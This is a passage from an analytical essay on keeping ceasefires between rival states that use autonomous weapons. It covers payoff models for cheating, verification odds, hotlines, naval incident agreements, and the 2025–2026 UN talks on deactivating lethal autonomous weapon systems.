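If South pauses, North gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so it does best to pause. If South continues, North gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it does best to continue. Both states want a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. If North thinks South will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so North should pause if q is above one half. Here, a reassuring message can be enough, since neither side would gain by lying.

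Suppose a side that attacks during the other's pause gets 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then better for North whatever South does, and likewise for South. Both continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassuring messages don't solve it, because a side that planned to cheat would send the same ones.

Verification can restore the pause. Let d be the probability that South detects cheating in time to resume fighting, which gives both sides a payoff of 1. North's expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. This is less than the 4 it gets from pausing if d is above one quarter, so with these payoffs, even verification that usually fails to catch cheating in time can deter it.

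Short renewable pauses also limit what a side can gain by cheating before the other reacts. Suppose the sides renew the pause every hour, and either will refuse to renew it after an attack. A cheater gains 1 unit in the current hour and loses 3 for every later hour the pause would have lasted. Cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater expects the pause to last, on average, less than twenty minutes beyond that hour. If the sides can check only once a day, a cheater can gain 24 units before anyone reacts, so cheating is worthwhile even if the cheater expects the pause to last almost eight hours beyond that day.

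Rival states shouldn't announce when a pause will end. Neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the final hour, so each might attack an hour earlier to get ahead of the other. They can avoid setting an end time by having the pause renew automatically unless one of them objects.

The numbers are least reliable in the cases where a pause matters most, such as when one surprise attack could destroy South's fleet. North would then gain far more than 1, and South might have nothing left to retaliate with. Pauses are therefore easier to keep when both sides have forces that would survive if the other cheated for an hour.

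Accidents can also end a pause. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that a weapon out of contact attacks after the pause begins. Over 24 hours, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. If both sides resume fighting at the first attack, most pauses won't last a day. If they tolerate one attack a day, the chance that accidents alone end the pause that day falls to about 34%, but a cheater can also attack once without ending it. The two sides need some way to tell an accident from cheating.

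### What rivals could agree on

A hotline lets one government warn the other about a stray weapon before the weapon attacks. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took about twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. A telephone call is too slow to interrupt an exchange that grows for 100 seconds and ends, but if an automatic pause gives leaders fifteen minutes, they can use the hotline to talk. A hotline works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

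Rules of behaviour could prevent some exchanges from starting. In 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their ships had to stay clear of each other's formations and signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by, and they could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement applied only on and over the high seas. It set no minimum distance between ships and relied largely on captains' judgement.

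*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems. A major advantage is that neither navy would have to inspect the other's software. If an unmanned boat cuts across a formation, both sides can see it, and their officers can discuss it at the next meeting.

The 1972 rules would need rewriting, because an unmanned boat needs a more exact instruction than to be prudent. Suppose North tells South that its boats always turn away from a crewed ship at 500 metres. South then knows what to expect, but it can use a fishing boat to chase North's whole patrol out of the strait. If North keeps the distance secret, South can't exploit the rule, but it may misread an innocent turn as an attack run. A sensible compromise would be for North to publish what its boats will never do, such as fire first on a crewed ship, and keep the rest secret.

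Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them. The Allies combined similar measures when Germany surrendered in May 1945, ordering each German submarine still at sea to surface, report its position, fly a black flag and follow a set route to port. The previous night, a U-boat had sunk two merchant ships off Scotland, days after the German command had told its submarines to stop attacking. The defeated German navy had to accept the Allies' terms, but neither North nor South would willingly reveal all its positions during a ceasefire that might soon collapse.

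North could reveal much less by naming an area for ships to avoid. If a submarine can attack within three kilometres, it threatens about 28 square kilometres at a time. If North declared a box 40 kilometres on each side, South's ships would be safe outside it, but South would still have to search 1,600 square kilometres to find the submarine. But a box of that size outside South's main port looks very like a blockade. South would want the box to end at a fixed time, which the submarine's permission makes possible.

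After a ceasefire, the sides could exchange what might be called deactivation data, much as the 1996 mine protocol already requires them to share minefield records. For each group of weapons out of contact, North would report:

- how many there are and which area they may be in
- the latest time at which any of them could attack
- what a halted one does, such as float to the surface and show a light

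An attack inside the declared area before the declared time would then look like an accident, and an attack anywhere else would look like cheating. North could abuse this by declaring a late time and attacking until then. South might therefore accept such declarations only for weapons North launched before the agreement, and only if North compensates it for every late attack.

### Secrecy and software

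States guard the information that would make their promises credible. To prove that a drone stops when it receives a certain signal, North would have to show South how the drone recognises that signal, and South might then learn to imitate the signal. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the UN expert talks in September 2026 that their report should not require states to share source code or training data. Many other governments that make drones would presumably insist on the same.

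Inspecting the software might not help much. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts could check that measurement against an objective standard, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can't yet examine a neural network and show what harm it might do with evidence that other experts would accept as conclusive. Even if they could, an army that retrains its models every night could load a different one after the inspectors left.

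This objection is strong against any treaty that depends on what a program would do in future. It is weaker against a pause, because weapons can be halted in a way that inspectors can physically check. North could land its drones, take out their batteries and store the batteries in a separate building, and inspectors could confirm this without access to the code.

Inspectors wouldn't need to open every container either. Suppose North declares 1,000 containers of disabled drones but hides working ones in 20 of them. Inspectors who open 15 containers at random have about a 26% chance of finding working drones, just over the 25% that made cheating not worth the risk in the earlier example. Opening 100 raises the chance to about 88%. But small drones are easy to hide, and inspecting declared containers won't find any kept in an undeclared barn.

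Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal AI arms control. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Hotlines and incidents agreements are examples. These measures leave every weapon in place, which makes them easier to agree on but limits what they can achieve.

A halt is even harder to verify for decision aids. During a ceasefire, South could in principle see that North's drones were on the ground, but not whether a headquarters was still using version 4.2 of a decision aid to prepare the next day's target list. The practical course is to pause attacks and accept that planning will continue.

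### The United Nations text

The most formal attempt at common rules is taking place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. A group of governmental experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements for a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Under the draft, states should, among other measures, ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

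The words "and/or" let a state choose either safeguard and leave out the other:

| What the designers include | Weapon still in contact when a ceasefire begins | Weapon out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation by order only | Stops on the order | May keep attacking |
| A self-stopping mechanism only | May attack until the mechanism acts | May attack until the mechanism acts |
| Both | Stops on the order | May attack until the mechanism acts |

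All three designs satisfy the clause, but only the last handles both cases properly. The draft also sets no time limits. A submarine that deactivates itself after a year would count as having a self-deactivation mechanism, and one navy could take "timely" to mean ten seconds while another took it to mean a day. The clause would be much more useful for a ceasefire if it required both safeguards and made each state declare the longest time a weapon could attack after losing contact.

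The draft's definition covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target. It leaves out decision aids such as the map program at the allied headquarters, which can't engage targets itself, even though its errors can lead artillery to fire at a farmer's truck.

In September 2026 the experts met for the last time under their mandate and argued about how firm the measures should be. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that all of them were necessary, though the details would vary from case to case. Israel later called them practical tools for particular circumstances, not requirements for every situation. Pakistan warned against turning them into a menu. Norway liked wording that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which may be why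 so many governments could accept it. The wording also lets a state whose weapons have no recall mechanism argue that it has broken no commitment.

Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore made the best practical objection, that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air defence system that has only seconds to act. Norway answered that people would need that capacity only when the law required a new judgement. Singapore's objection holds for a gun that fires for seven seconds, but not for a submarine that waits for a week, because a war can end in that time. A rule could reasonably require more ways to halt a weapon the longer it operates.

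The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The day before, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had removed a paragraph on making and transferring such weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. On 4 September he also explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. That would seem to cover a missile battery with an automatic mode even while its crew approves every shot.

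More changes came at the end. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human control. France listed several missing subjects, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, but did not mention deactivation. This omission suggests that some form of the deactivation clause survived. It doesn't show whether the clause kept "and/or", so the analysis of those words applies to the December draft.

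The text is not binding in either form. France and Portugal stressed during the talks that it was not a treaty, and Türkiye put on record that it creates no new obligations. According to a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the final report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That is a fair criticism of the text as regulation. But governments that had disagreed for a decade about what an autonomous weapon is now have a common description, and they could hardly agree to halt such weapons without one.

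### The November compromise

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Supporters of a treaty wanted to start negotiating one. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that by the end of the experts' session in March, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, put a formal proposal to the conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

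Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. In March it had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That phrase concerns how carefully a commander acts, not whether anyone can still stop the weapon. But the United States also favoured voluntary exchanges between states about how they apply the law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. States could use such exchanges to share details of their lost-link rules and time limits without a treaty.

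The Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026) went further than what the experts had agreed. It called for negotiations on a binding agreement in 2027, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before a weapon strikes it. The bus is no longer a target, but a weapon that can't be updated cannot take account of the change. Limiting targets to objects such as tanks and warships would therefore reduce the harm when a halt fails, provided the weapon recognises them correctly.

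The conference agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because, the conference president said, some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations, A News reports.

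The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision for everyone, a far broader power than an ally's red card against a single strike. Most of the objecting states' rivals would see little point in a treaty without them, which is the best argument for staying in this forum even though it is slow. The 1972 naval agreement, however, needed only two signatures. North and South could agree between themselves on a trigger for their patrol boats, a hotline and a form for reporting lost submarines before the experts in Geneva have finished.
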